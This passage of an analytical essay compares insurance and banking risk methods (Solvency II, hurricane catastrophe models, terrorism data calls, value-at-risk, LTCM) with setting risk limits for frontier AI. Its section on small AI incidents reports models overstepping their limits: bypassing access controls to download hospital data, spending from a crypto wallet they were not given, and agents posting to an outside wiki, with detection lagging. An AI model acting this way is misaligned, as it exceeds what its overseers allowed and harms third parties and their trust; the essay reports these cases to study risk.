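AI companies make a similar decision when considering whether to release a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, much as Solvency II does. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. Some laws also use compute thresholds, based on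 the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Training compute, like the old insurance ratios, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

Risk thresholds can help a company decide where to put its capability thresholds. In an invented example, the limit is a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. The company estimates a 1% chance that a group will attempt such an attack in a given year, a 2% chance that a model with a certain level of biological skill would supply what the group lacks, and a 10% chance that the attack would then kill that many. Multiplying these probabilities gives 20 in a million, 20 times the limit. The company would therefore set its capability threshold no higher than this level of skill, and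 before releasing the model it would need safeguards that stop at least 95% of such attempts.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds concern the harm itself, allow companies to treat different dangers consistently, and make it harder to decide after the fact that whatever risk a model poses is acceptable. The main problem is that risk estimates are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and much of the relevant information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about possible attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. In the example above, changing the 2% to 0.1% would remove the need for any safeguards, and an outsider would struggle to prove the change wrong. One partial remedy is to have separate outside assessors estimate each step.

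In 2024, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies with capability thresholds, but seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause a catastrophe than on how likely it was to do so.

By late 2025 this had changed little. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that public attempts to estimate AI risk still mostly measured what AI models can do. They argue that a capability score should be an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who might misuse the AI, what they would attack and what might stop them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Touzet and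 colleagues suggest also requiring developers to model the routes from hazard to harm and having independent experts check the work. Regulators would then compare the results with a preset limit before certifying an AI model for release.

A common limit on the chance of failure in AI would resemble the one in Solvency II, but insurance regulators have a standard formula that any insurer can apply to its accounts. AI regulators have no equivalent, so two developers could report the same risk after making very different assumptions. Until developers share a method, a common limit would be a much less reliable standard for AI than it is for insurance.

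### What AI leaders think the odds are

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe from several prominent figures in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

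These figures are personal judgements, and Hinton himself calls such numbers a "wild guess". Some people define catastrophe as human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. The estimates also have no fixed period, which matters a lot when comparing them with an annual limit. The table converts three of them into the steady annual chance that would produce the same total.

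| Total chance of catastrophe | If spread over 10 years | If spread over 30 years | If spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% a year | 0.35% a year | 0.11% a year |
| 20% | 2.2% a year | 0.74% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 25% | 2.8% a year | 0.95% a year | 0.29% a year |

A 10% chance of catastrophe is about twice the insurance limit if spread over ten years, but below it if spread over 30. Spreading the risk evenly may also be misleading, since much of it could fall in the few years when the most powerful systems first appear.

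However, Solvency II's limit applies to the failure of one insurer, after which other insurers carry on. Limits on deaths are a better comparison. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators allow a hazardous activity to expose any one person to at most a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, they cite a survey in which the acceptable annual chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The lowest figure in the table is about 1,000 times the one-in-a-million limit for individuals. Even if a 10% estimate were a hundred times too high, the remaining risk, spread over a century, would be one in 100,000 a year, or ten times that limit.

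Regulators sometimes accept more risk in return for greater benefits, and AI may bring far greater benefits than a chemical plant. That could be a reason to tolerate more risk from AI, but somebody would have to make the case openly and decide how much extra risk the benefits justify.

### Who should set the limit?

In nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they meet the standard. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, AI companies mostly govern themselves. A company that releases a model has in effect accepted some level of risk for everyone, whether or not it has written down a number. Koessler and colleagues consider it most legitimate for regulators to set the limit. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave the decision to policymakers and democratic debate, because it depends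 on values as well as technical knowledge.

Technical expertise alone does not give anyone the right to choose the tolerable chance of failure. An actuary can estimate what a 1-in-1,000 standard would cost, but how much more people should pay for it is a political question. Before proposing Solvency II, the European Commission held a public hearing with 191 participants and received more than 147 responses to an online questionnaire. The EU's governments and parliament then had to agree to the law. Policyholders bear much of the risk, but they also benefit from cheaper cover and can often choose a safer insurer.

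The people at risk from AI have no such choice. Someone killed in an attack that a model made possible may never have used it and may have lived in a country with no say over the company that built it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI risk threshold may need to count harm anywhere in the world, but a national regulator answers only to its own country.

A country that acts alone would also face the complaint British insurers made to the FSA, that stricter rules at home help competitors abroad. The EU dealt with this among its members by agreeing on a common limit, which took more than ten years, from the working hypothesis of 2005 to the start of Solvency II in 2016.

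## How can a loss be priced before it has ever happened?

Under a 1-in-200 standard, a property insurer must hold enough capital for storms far worse than any in its own records. American insurers used to estimate hurricane losses from the previous 5 to 25 years of claims, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018). Those years had been quiet. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling firm Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, later told Business Insurance that people had thought the worst case was about $7 billion. The first hurricane model produced loss estimates of up to $60 billion, but even the companies that used it did not believe the figure.

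Insurers had also lost track of what they were insuring. They had once marked each property with a pin on a map, to avoid having too many in the path of one fire or storm. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked at AIR, recount that this practice had largely died out by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and no major disaster had shown the need for it. Population density on the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990, so insurers could not tell from old claims what a storm would now cost.

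Hurricane Andrew struck Florida south of Miami on 24 August 1992. Within hours, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Most of the industry was sceptical, and its early projections were around $5 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). The final figure was $15.5 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries counts nine insurers that failed, Churney and Ma count 11, and a trade body cited by Insurance Journal counts at least 16 over 1992 and 1993. The failures left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to PropertyCasualty360.

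Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm should have surprised nobody. Its winds were about as strong as those of Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, but Dade County in Florida alone had more than half as many people as all of South Carolina. Meteorologists later upgraded Andrew to the top category, so it was a rarer storm than she thought. AIR's simulations already included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion. An insurer that prepares only for the storms it has seen can miss much larger losses, because the cost depends heavily on where a storm lands. In 2017 AIR estimated that a repeat of Andrew would cost about $56 billion, while a similar storm coming ashore eight miles further north would cost more than $138 billion.

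### From simulated storms to a price

A catastrophe model starts with a catalogue of thousands of invented events. For hurricanes, modellers use weather records and atmospheric science to vary the track, size and strength of each storm and to estimate how often it would occur per year. The invented storms fill gaps in the historical record. Texas, for example, can go 150 years without a Category 5 hurricane and still be at risk of one.

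For each storm, the model calculates the peak wind speed at every insured address. It then estimates the damage from the share of their value that buildings of that type lose on average at that speed, and applies the terms of each policy. Suppose a storm would on average destroy 20% of a house insured for $300,000, or $60,000. If the deductible is 2% of the insured value, the owner pays the first $6,000 and the insurer pays the remaining $54,000. The insurer's loss from that storm is the sum of its payments on all its policies.

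Repeating this for the whole catalogue produces a table of losses and rates. This one has only three storms.

| Loss | Annual rate | Rate × loss | Annual rate of a loss this large or larger | Average gap between such losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02 | $20 million | 0.026 | 38 years |
| $10 billion | 0.005 | $50 million | 0.006 | 167 years |
| $40 billion | 0.001 | $40 million | 0.001 | 1,000 years |

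The third column adds up to an average annual loss of $110 million. The last two columns form the loss curve, which insurers call an exceedance curve. It shows that a loss of $10 billion or more happens about once in 167 years.

The insurer needs a safety loading on top of the $110 million. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, reinsurance price negotiations often start from the average annual loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In this example the standard deviation is about $1.46 billion, 13 times the average. If the insurer adds a tenth of the standard deviation, the price is $256 million, more than twice the average loss.

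The price depends heavily on the rarest storm. If its rate is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the average annual loss rises by 36% to $150 million, and the price to $343 million. A loss of $10 billion or more would then come about once in 143 years. But the 1-in-200 loss is still $10 billion, so a capital requirement set at that level would not change. Weather records can hardly show which rate is right, because a century without such a storm is likely at either rate.

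Andrew therefore tested only part of AIR's model. When the firm made its estimate, it already knew that the storm had hit and where. The estimate was good evidence that AIR could calculate the damage from a given hurricane, but weak evidence that it knew how often such hurricanes occur.

### What the modellers missed

Modellers can also leave out a cause of loss. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, they had overestimated the strength of the levees and had not fully allowed for the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Naik (2025), in *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers*, adds that insurers had poor data on commercial buildings, with wrong locations and values that were too low. Clark told him that these data are still strikingly bad. One obstacle to improving them is that a higher, more accurate value probably means a higher premium.

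Modellers have since added storm surge. But traditional models had concentrated on the coast, and in 2024 Hurricane Helene caused floods and landslides far inland, including in the mountain city of Asheville, North Carolina. Many homeowners there had no flood insurance. Clark describes a trap in which insurers will not cover risks they cannot model, and people find cover too expensive where the danger is obvious.

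Insurers have survived better since Andrew. Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida companies became insolvent after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, none of them because of Katrina, and they give catastrophe models part of the credit. But insurers had also raised prices and deductibles after Andrew, and Florida had set up a state fund that reinsures them against hurricanes.

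A model's loss estimates can change sharply even when the insured buildings stay the same. In 2011 the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) revised its US hurricane model, and its loss estimates for the portfolios it analysed rose by 20% to 100%, PropertyCasualty360 reports. An insurer with just enough capital under the old version could have been far short under the new one. Different models also produce different estimates for the same storm. If Hurricane Andrew were repeated on the same track today, Clark's current firm estimates losses of $70 billion, while RMS and another modeller, Verisk, estimate roughly $100 billion, according to Insurance Journal.

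The American Academy of Actuaries argues that past claims are an even less stable guide. But it notes that modelling firms keep some of their core assumptions secret, which makes it hard for an insurer to judge which model to trust.

In 1995, Florida created a public commission that has independent experts review each hurricane model. An insurer that uses a hurricane model to justify its home insurance prices in the state must use one the commission has accepted, so it can't justify a low price with a model that no outsider has examined. The experts can check a model's wind and damage calculations against real storms, but they can't check its rate for a 1-in-1,000-year hurricane that way.

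### Attacks that nobody has seen

Hurricane modellers can use physics and a long weather record. Insurers have no equivalent for terrorism, and terrorists can change their plans in response to defences. Before September 2001, American commercial policies normally covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks that month cost insurers about $60 billion in current dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers then cut back the terrorism cover they offered.

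Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and shares the largest losses with them. In 2025, if the industry's losses passed $200 million, the government would have paid 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible. The programme capped combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion.

The programme also includes an annual data call, in which the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office invents an attack and insurers estimate what they would pay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe the latest scenario, in which terrorists blow up a fuel-laden cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and use malware to disable a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies the location, the deaths and injuries, and the extent of the damage. Each insurer then works out which of its policies would cover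 the losses.

The insurers' answers added up to about $14.6 billion, based on figures in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Nearly 90% of this came from the cyberattack. Property damage and injured workers accounted for only about $1.6 billion, close to the total for the previous year's hypothetical attack on Newark, New Jersey. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion of the $14.6 billion and later recovered it through surcharges on commercial policies.

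The exercise leaves out small insurers and most liability claims. More importantly, it does not estimate how likely the attack is, so it cannot produce a price. A loss of $14.6 billion adds $146 million to the average annual loss if it happens once a century, and $1.5 million if it happens once in 10,000 years.

For cyberattacks, the Federal Insurance Office has also used a commercial model that does include frequencies. It simulated self-spreading ransomware hitting a set of policies based on data from 61 insurers. The losses were zero at the 1-in-50-year level, $3.3 billion at 1 in 100 and $49 billion at 1 in 1,000. A similar real attack, WannaCry in 2017, cost insurers an estimated $60 million. The 1-in-1,000-year figure is about 800 times that, so it must depend mostly on the modellers' assumptions. The office ran the simulation 10,000 times, which makes the arithmetic more precise but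 adds no evidence about how often such attacks occur.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the terrorism exercise to frontier AI and asking for probabilities as well as losses. The aim is to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. Insurers made this assumption before Hurricane Andrew.

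The proposal divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened (observed), those that somebody has described but that have not happened (imagined), and those nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues call the last group *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Scenario writers try to move events from this group into the imagined one.

An agency first writes a detailed story of a disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Ideally, the story includes a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency publishes the story with an updated estimate of the total risk, then starts another.

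The estimate of the average annual loss from sudden catastrophes is:

λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

Here λ is the number of events a year and ξ is the average loss from each. Contributions from different kinds of event add together, as in the hurricane table. For observed events, λ is the number of past events divided by the years of records, and ξ is their average loss. For imagined events, the underwriters supply both numbers.

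Suppose observed AI incidents happen five times a year and cost $10 million each, or $50 million a year. Underwriters judge that an AI-assisted cyberattack costing $20 billion would happen once a century, which adds $200 million a year. They expect a biological attack costing $100 billion once in 1,000 years, which adds $100 million a year. The total is $350 million a year, and six-sevenths of it, or $300 million, comes from imagined events that have never happened. An analyst who informally accounts for only a share π of this imagined risk will underestimate the total by (1 − π) × λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined), where λ is the yearly frequency and ξ is the average cost. If π is a half, the analyst arrives at $200 million, which is $150 million too low.

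Carpenter and colleagues prove this result in general, but they measure the shortfall against their own estimate, not the true risk. The proof therefore shows only that leaving out imagined disasters lowers the estimate. Whether the higher estimate is more accurate depends on the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses cancel out on average, and no real disaster is available to check this. They do consider overly anxious underwriters who exaggerate a danger so much that a regulator blocks a useful technology. Their main safeguard is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters can judge a frightening story sceptically.

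The basic model also assumes that catastrophes arrive independently, like claims in the Cramér–Lundberg model. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that a failed power grid could bring down other systems. They also assume that the average loss is finite, which is not true of the heaviest-tailed distributions. Because the estimate is an average, a $10 billion loss every ten years counts the same as a $1 trillion loss every 1,000 years, although the larger loss is far more likely to ruin whoever has to pay it.

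A more practical difficulty is deciding what the underwriters are pricing. One terrorism data call described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. These details help an insurer work out its losses, but there is almost no chance of exactly that attack. If an attack happens once a century on average and could take 1,000 equally likely forms, each form happens on average once in 100,000 years. Underwriters who priced only the form described would miss almost all of the risk. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that it is unclear which details matter for the estimate.

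Publishing the stories is also risky, since terrorists could learn from them. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also choose actions that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for experts to share and check them.

In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit called on the US government to set up a data call for AI. They point out that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run and that at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The most serious objection is that an AI catastrophe, unlike a bomb in one city, could be global and trigger other catastrophes. They reply that the damage would often be of a kind insurers already estimate, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in late 2001.

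The reply is convincing for losses but less so for probabilities. Insurers know which policies they have sold, so they could estimate their losses from a week without cloud services, whether a terrorist or an AI system caused it. They have no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to try such an attack or to succeed. Terrorism insurance also recovered with a government backstop and a $100 billion cap, while estimated losses in one data call scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. Still, the exercise is cheap and could reveal weak points worth fixing, even if the probability estimates are poor.

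### Small AI incidents as loss data

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had already published 19 cases in which its models acted against instructions or without authorisation (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment.

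Fitting a curve to these cases and extending it to catastrophes would be almost useless, even with much better data. The 19 cases date from January to early October, a rate of about 25 a year. Suppose that the cost of each were known exactly, that costs followed a Pareto distribution, and that the best estimate of the tail index was 1.5. With only 19 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the index would run from about 0.9 to 2.2. An incident 10,000 times as costly as the smallest would then happen about once in 160 years at the low end of that interval and about once in 40 million years at the high end.

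The real data are weaker still, because nobody has put a cost on most of these incidents and a catastrophe might have entirely different causes. The list may also be incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, so it could find more incidents even if its models behave better. It has also cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, so the old incident rate may no longer apply.

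The incidents are more useful as evidence about the individual steps of a larger disaster. Hurricane modellers similarly use ordinary storms to learn how wind damages a roof. An underwriter pricing a scenario in which an AI agent breaks into a hospital network needs to know how likely the developer is to notice in time. The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. In the hospital data case, the model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether its actions were ethical, but an automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour.

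To turn such evidence into a rate, an underwriter would also need to know how many tasks the agents had carried out and what systems they could reach. Nineteen incidents in 100,000 tasks would be far more worrying than 19 in a billion. If the number of agents doubles each year, last year's incident count will underestimate next year's, even if each agent is as safe as before. Florida's insurers underestimated their losses in this way before Hurricane Andrew, because they relied on old claims and stopped counting the new houses on the coast.

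## What did value-at-risk miss?

Property insurers turned to simulated disasters because their own claims records were too short. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies seemed better placed, because markets produce new prices every day. In the 1990s, these banks based their main measure of risk, value-at-risk (VaR), on those prices.

The idea behind value-at-risk (VaR) was in use before it had that name. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told securities firms to hold enough capital to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses they might make in the 30 days it could take to close down a troubled firm. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) calls this a rudimentary VaR. In the late 1980s the bank JP Morgan built a system that covered its whole business. Each trading desk reported how much it would gain or lose if any of several hundred prices and interest rates moved.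 The bank combined these reports into one figure, the loss it expected to exceed on only one day in 20.

Clients who saw the system in 1993 asked to buy it. JP Morgan did not sell software, so in October 1994 it gave away the method and the data under the name RiskMetrics. The method was not a technical breakthrough, according to Holton, but the publicity made VaR widely known.

Regulators soon began using VaR too. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed fixed charges for trading risk, and critics objected that many banks already had better models of their own. The Committee's 1996 amendment, in force from 1998, let a bank use its own VaR model if its supervisor approved. The model had to produce a ten-day VaR at 99% confidence, and the bank generally needed capital of three times its recent average VaR.

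### From past prices to one number

*Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996) describes three ways to calculate VaR. In historical simulation, a bank works out what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The sixth-worst result is the one-day 99% VaR, because only five days, or 1%, were worse. In the variance-covariance method, the bank assumes results follow a bell curve, so it needs only the standard deviation of each price and the correlations between them. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 times the portfolio's standard deviation. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws thousands of random price moves from an assumed distribution.

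A portfolio worth $100 million with a daily standard deviation of 1% has a one-day VaR of $2.33 million if its returns follow a bell curve. If each day's result is independent of the last, risk grows with the square root of time, so the ten-day VaR is √10 times as large, or $7.4 million. The capital requirement is three times that, about $22 million.

Supervisors check such models by back-testing, which means comparing the one-day VaR with what the bank gained or lost on each of the past 250 trading days. Losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR on two or three of those days. Up to four such days cause no concern. At five, the multiplier of three starts to rise, and it reaches four at ten days. The test is weak, because a bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of four or fewer such days in a year. The count also ignores the size of losses, so a loss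 $1 above VaR has the same effect as a loss $1 billion above it.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began trading in 1994 under John Meriwether, who had built a celebrated bond-trading group at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, two leading finance theorists.

LTCM specialised in convergence trades, bets that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. MacKenzie's *Arbitrage* gives the example of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of one oil group in a fixed ratio. Yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than the equivalent Shell shares. A fund could buy $100 of Shell shares and sell $108 of borrowed Royal Dutch shares, which it would have to buy back later. A change in the oil price would affect both holdings about equally. If the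 gap closed, the fund would make $8. If the gap widened to 17% first, the fund would be down $9 until the gap narrowed again.

Most such gaps were tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. In one typical trade, it held a $5 billion position with $100 million to $125 million of its own money and earned $35 million within eight months. Investors received about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997.

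At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors. That left it with capital of $4.8 billion, but it kept its positions about as large as before, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1999), in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*. At the end of August 1998 the fund had assets of more than $125 billion, over 25 times its January capital. It also held futures with a face value above $500 billion, swaps above $750 billion and other derivatives above $150 billion. (Face value is the sum used to calculate payments, and far more than the fund could expect to lose.)

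LTCM used VaR too, and cautiously by the standards of the time. Its model estimated the fund's volatility at 14.5% a year, above the 11% the fund had actually experienced. On capital of $4.8 billion, 14.5% a year is a typical swing of about $44 million a day or $200 million a month.

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. LTCM owned few Russian assets, but the default made investors everywhere want whatever was safest and easiest to sell. In many markets, LTCM had sold that asset and bought a similar but less popular one. On 21 August it lost $550 million, more than 12 times the typical daily swing. Over the month it lost $1.8 billion, nine times the typical monthly swing, which left it with capital of $2.3 billion.

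Fear that LTCM would collapse then made a collapse more likely. Meriwether's fax telling investors about the August losses was on the internet within minutes. LTCM owned a few hurricane bonds, which investors buy to take on insurers' storm risk. On 2 September the price of such bonds fell by 20%, although hurricanes had not become more likely. Banks that had bought stock-market options from LTCM valued them on the assumption that it would fail, and demanded collateral based on those valuations. MacKenzie reports that this cost the fund about $1 billion, nearly half of its September losses.

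LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would together lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the main ones together, and fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The New York Fed hosted the talks and encouraged a deal but contributed no money. The previous owners kept about $400 million, a tenth of what their stake had recently been worth. The new owners had sold off the portfolio by December 1999. The gap between Royal Dutch and Shell closed in 2001, as LTCM had bet it would, but the fund had not had enough capital left to wait.

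### Which assumptions failed

LTCM estimated its correlations from five years of data, most of them calm. In *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) blames the fund's reliance on short-term history and its concentration of risk. He also criticises it for using the same estimates to choose its positions and to measure their risk. All such estimates contain errors, and a fund that looks for trades with high returns and low measured risk will tend to pick the ones whose risk it has underestimated. Its portfolio will then be riskier than the model's estimate, even if the estimates for individual trades are right on average.

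Calm prices can also depend on a policy that is about to end. Before January 2015, the Swiss central bank limited how far the franc could rise against the euro, so recent prices showed little sign of danger. When the bank dropped the limit, the franc moved violently. Esho and colleagues count this among at least 15 episodes of market stress since the 2008 crisis and cite it as an example of the limits of models and historical data.

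The correlations between LTCM's trades also rose, to around 0.7 in the crisis. LTCM had measured them at 0.1 or less and, as a precaution, had run analyses at about 0.3. For a fund with 20 equal trades, each with a typical swing of $10 million, the whole portfolio's typical swing is $76 million at a correlation of 0.1, $116 million at 0.3 and $169 million at 0.7. Going from 0.3 to 0.7 makes the portfolio about one and a half times as risky, which is serious but far too little to explain a loss nine times the typical swing. The individual price gaps must also have moved much further than LTCM had allowed for.

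VaR calculations also assumed that a firm could sell at close to the latest price. LTCM's positions were too large for that. In several futures markets it held more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, and in a few well over 10%. When it tried to sell, few traders wanted to buy, and those who guessed what it owned had good reason to wait.

MacKenzie's main explanation is imitation. Other banks and hedge funds had seen LTCM's profits and built up many of the same positions. In July 1998 Salomon Brothers closed its own US arbitrage desk and sold the holdings quickly, which moved prices against everyone with similar trades. After the Russian default, managers and investors elsewhere lost patience and sold as well. LTCM had realised that arbitrage traders would make its trades somewhat correlated, but it expected those traders to buy when prices became attractive, and most of them sold instead.

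The Working Group emphasises leverage instead. MacKenzie replies that LTCM's ratio of about 27 to 1 in early 1998 equalled the average for the five biggest investment banks at the end of that year. Both accounts can be true, since leverage explains why the fund could not survive the losses and imitation helps explain why the losses were so large. But they imply different remedies, because a firm can calculate its leverage from its own books but can't see how many others hold the same trades. Regulators could have looked across firms, but the US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that they mostly examined one firm or market at a time.

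### When measuring risk adds to it

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) compare the problem to London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed violently on its opening day in 2000. A thousand pedestrians walking independently will almost never fall into step. But when a bridge moves sideways, everyone on it adjusts their balance at the same moment, which pushes it further. Later tests showed that the bridge barely moved with up to 156 people on it, and that adding ten more made the wobble much worse.

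Traders with VaR limits can behave in the same way. If a desk has a one-day limit of $10 million and its shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, it can hold about $430 million of them. When prices fall sharply and the measured standard deviation rises to 2%, the same limit allows only $215 million, so the desk has to sell half. Its sales push prices down and raise measured risk at other banks, which then have to sell too. Danielsson and Shin say that risk managers treat markets like roulette, in which the bets don't affect the wheel, but that markets are more like poker.

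The stock market crash of October 1987 had followed this pattern before VaR was common. Funds worth around $100 billion used portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell, according to a formula. Under the formula, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares in the days before the crash, but they managed only $4 billion, so a large backlog remained when markets opened on Monday 19 October. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) found in computer simulations that widespread use of VaR similarly led to lower prices, deeper and longer slumps and more volatility.

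Holton doubts that the effect is as strong as in 1987. Currency and bond markets have traders on both sides, so if VaR limits force all of them to cut back, some will be selling while others are buying. This is a fair point about ordinary currency trading, but in 1998 the arbitrage traders were mostly on the same side. It is less clear how much bank capital rules contributed that year, and Jorion has disputed that they did. British regulators took the general danger seriously enough to suspend a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The test checked whether insurers could survive a further 25% fall in share prices, and those that failed might have had to sell shares into a falling market.

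Shared AI models could create a similar problem. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the Federal Reserve study what happens when many institutions use AI agents built on the same underlying model. For example, 100 firms might each have a 1% chance a year that their agents make an error costing $10 million. For a single firm, the expected shortfall (ES) at 97.5%, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of years, is $4 million. If the errors are independent, the ES of the whole group is only about $0.4 million per firm, because few firms suffer errors in the same year. If all the errors come from one fault in a shared model, the ES stays at $4 million per firm however many firms join. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any one model in advance. They have not yet fitted their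 theoretical model to data from real AI systems.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 several funds that chose shares by computer lost large amounts within days. Goldman Sachs' flagship fund of this type was down 27% for the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how unlikely such moves would be under a bell curve. The table compares some of their results with the same calculation for a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which analysts often use for daily share returns.

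| Daily loss of at least | Bell curve: one day in | Heavy tail: one day in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 standard deviations | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 standard deviations | 3.1 billion years | 7 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 300 years |

Dowd and colleagues compare the chance of a single 25-standard-deviation day to that of winning a lottery 21 or 22 times in a row, at odds of one in 2.5 million each time. They dismiss the objection that real losses have heavier tails as irrelevant, since even a probability 10^100 times as large would still be negligible. But the table shows that a heavy enough tail makes one such day in three centuries believable. Even then, several in a row would not be believable if the days were independent, because two in a row would happen only about once in 22 million years.

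The days were probably not independent. In a report quoted in *The Quants Explain Disaster* (The New York Times, 2007), Goldman blamed funds that were cutting their borrowing in a market with too few buyers, and found no bad news about the companies whose shares had moved. The mechanism was much the same as in 1998.

The number of standard deviations in a loss also depends on the period used to measure volatility. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) reports that a simulated version of such a strategy lost 25% over three days that month, which was seven standard deviations based on volatility in 2006, a quiet year.

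In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb recalls hearing two LTCM partners describe their losses as a "10 sigma" event, meaning ten standard deviations. He argues that such an event is evidence against the model, not proof of bad luck. Someone might start out almost certain that losses follow a bell curve, giving a one-in-a-million chance to a heavy-tailed alternative in which a loss this large happens on one day in 10,000. Under the bell curve, the probability of such a loss is about 8 in 10^24, so after one occurs, the odds in favour of the heavy tail are about 13 trillion to one.

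VaR had some successes in the same period. According to The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), Goldman's risk measures, including VaR, gave signs in December 2006 that something was slightly wrong. Its managers took a closer look, and in the summer of 2007 the bank escaped the mortgage losses that hit its rivals. VaR is much more useful for noticing that an ordinary risk has changed than for estimating how much a firm could lose in a crisis.

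### Why two loans can look worse than one

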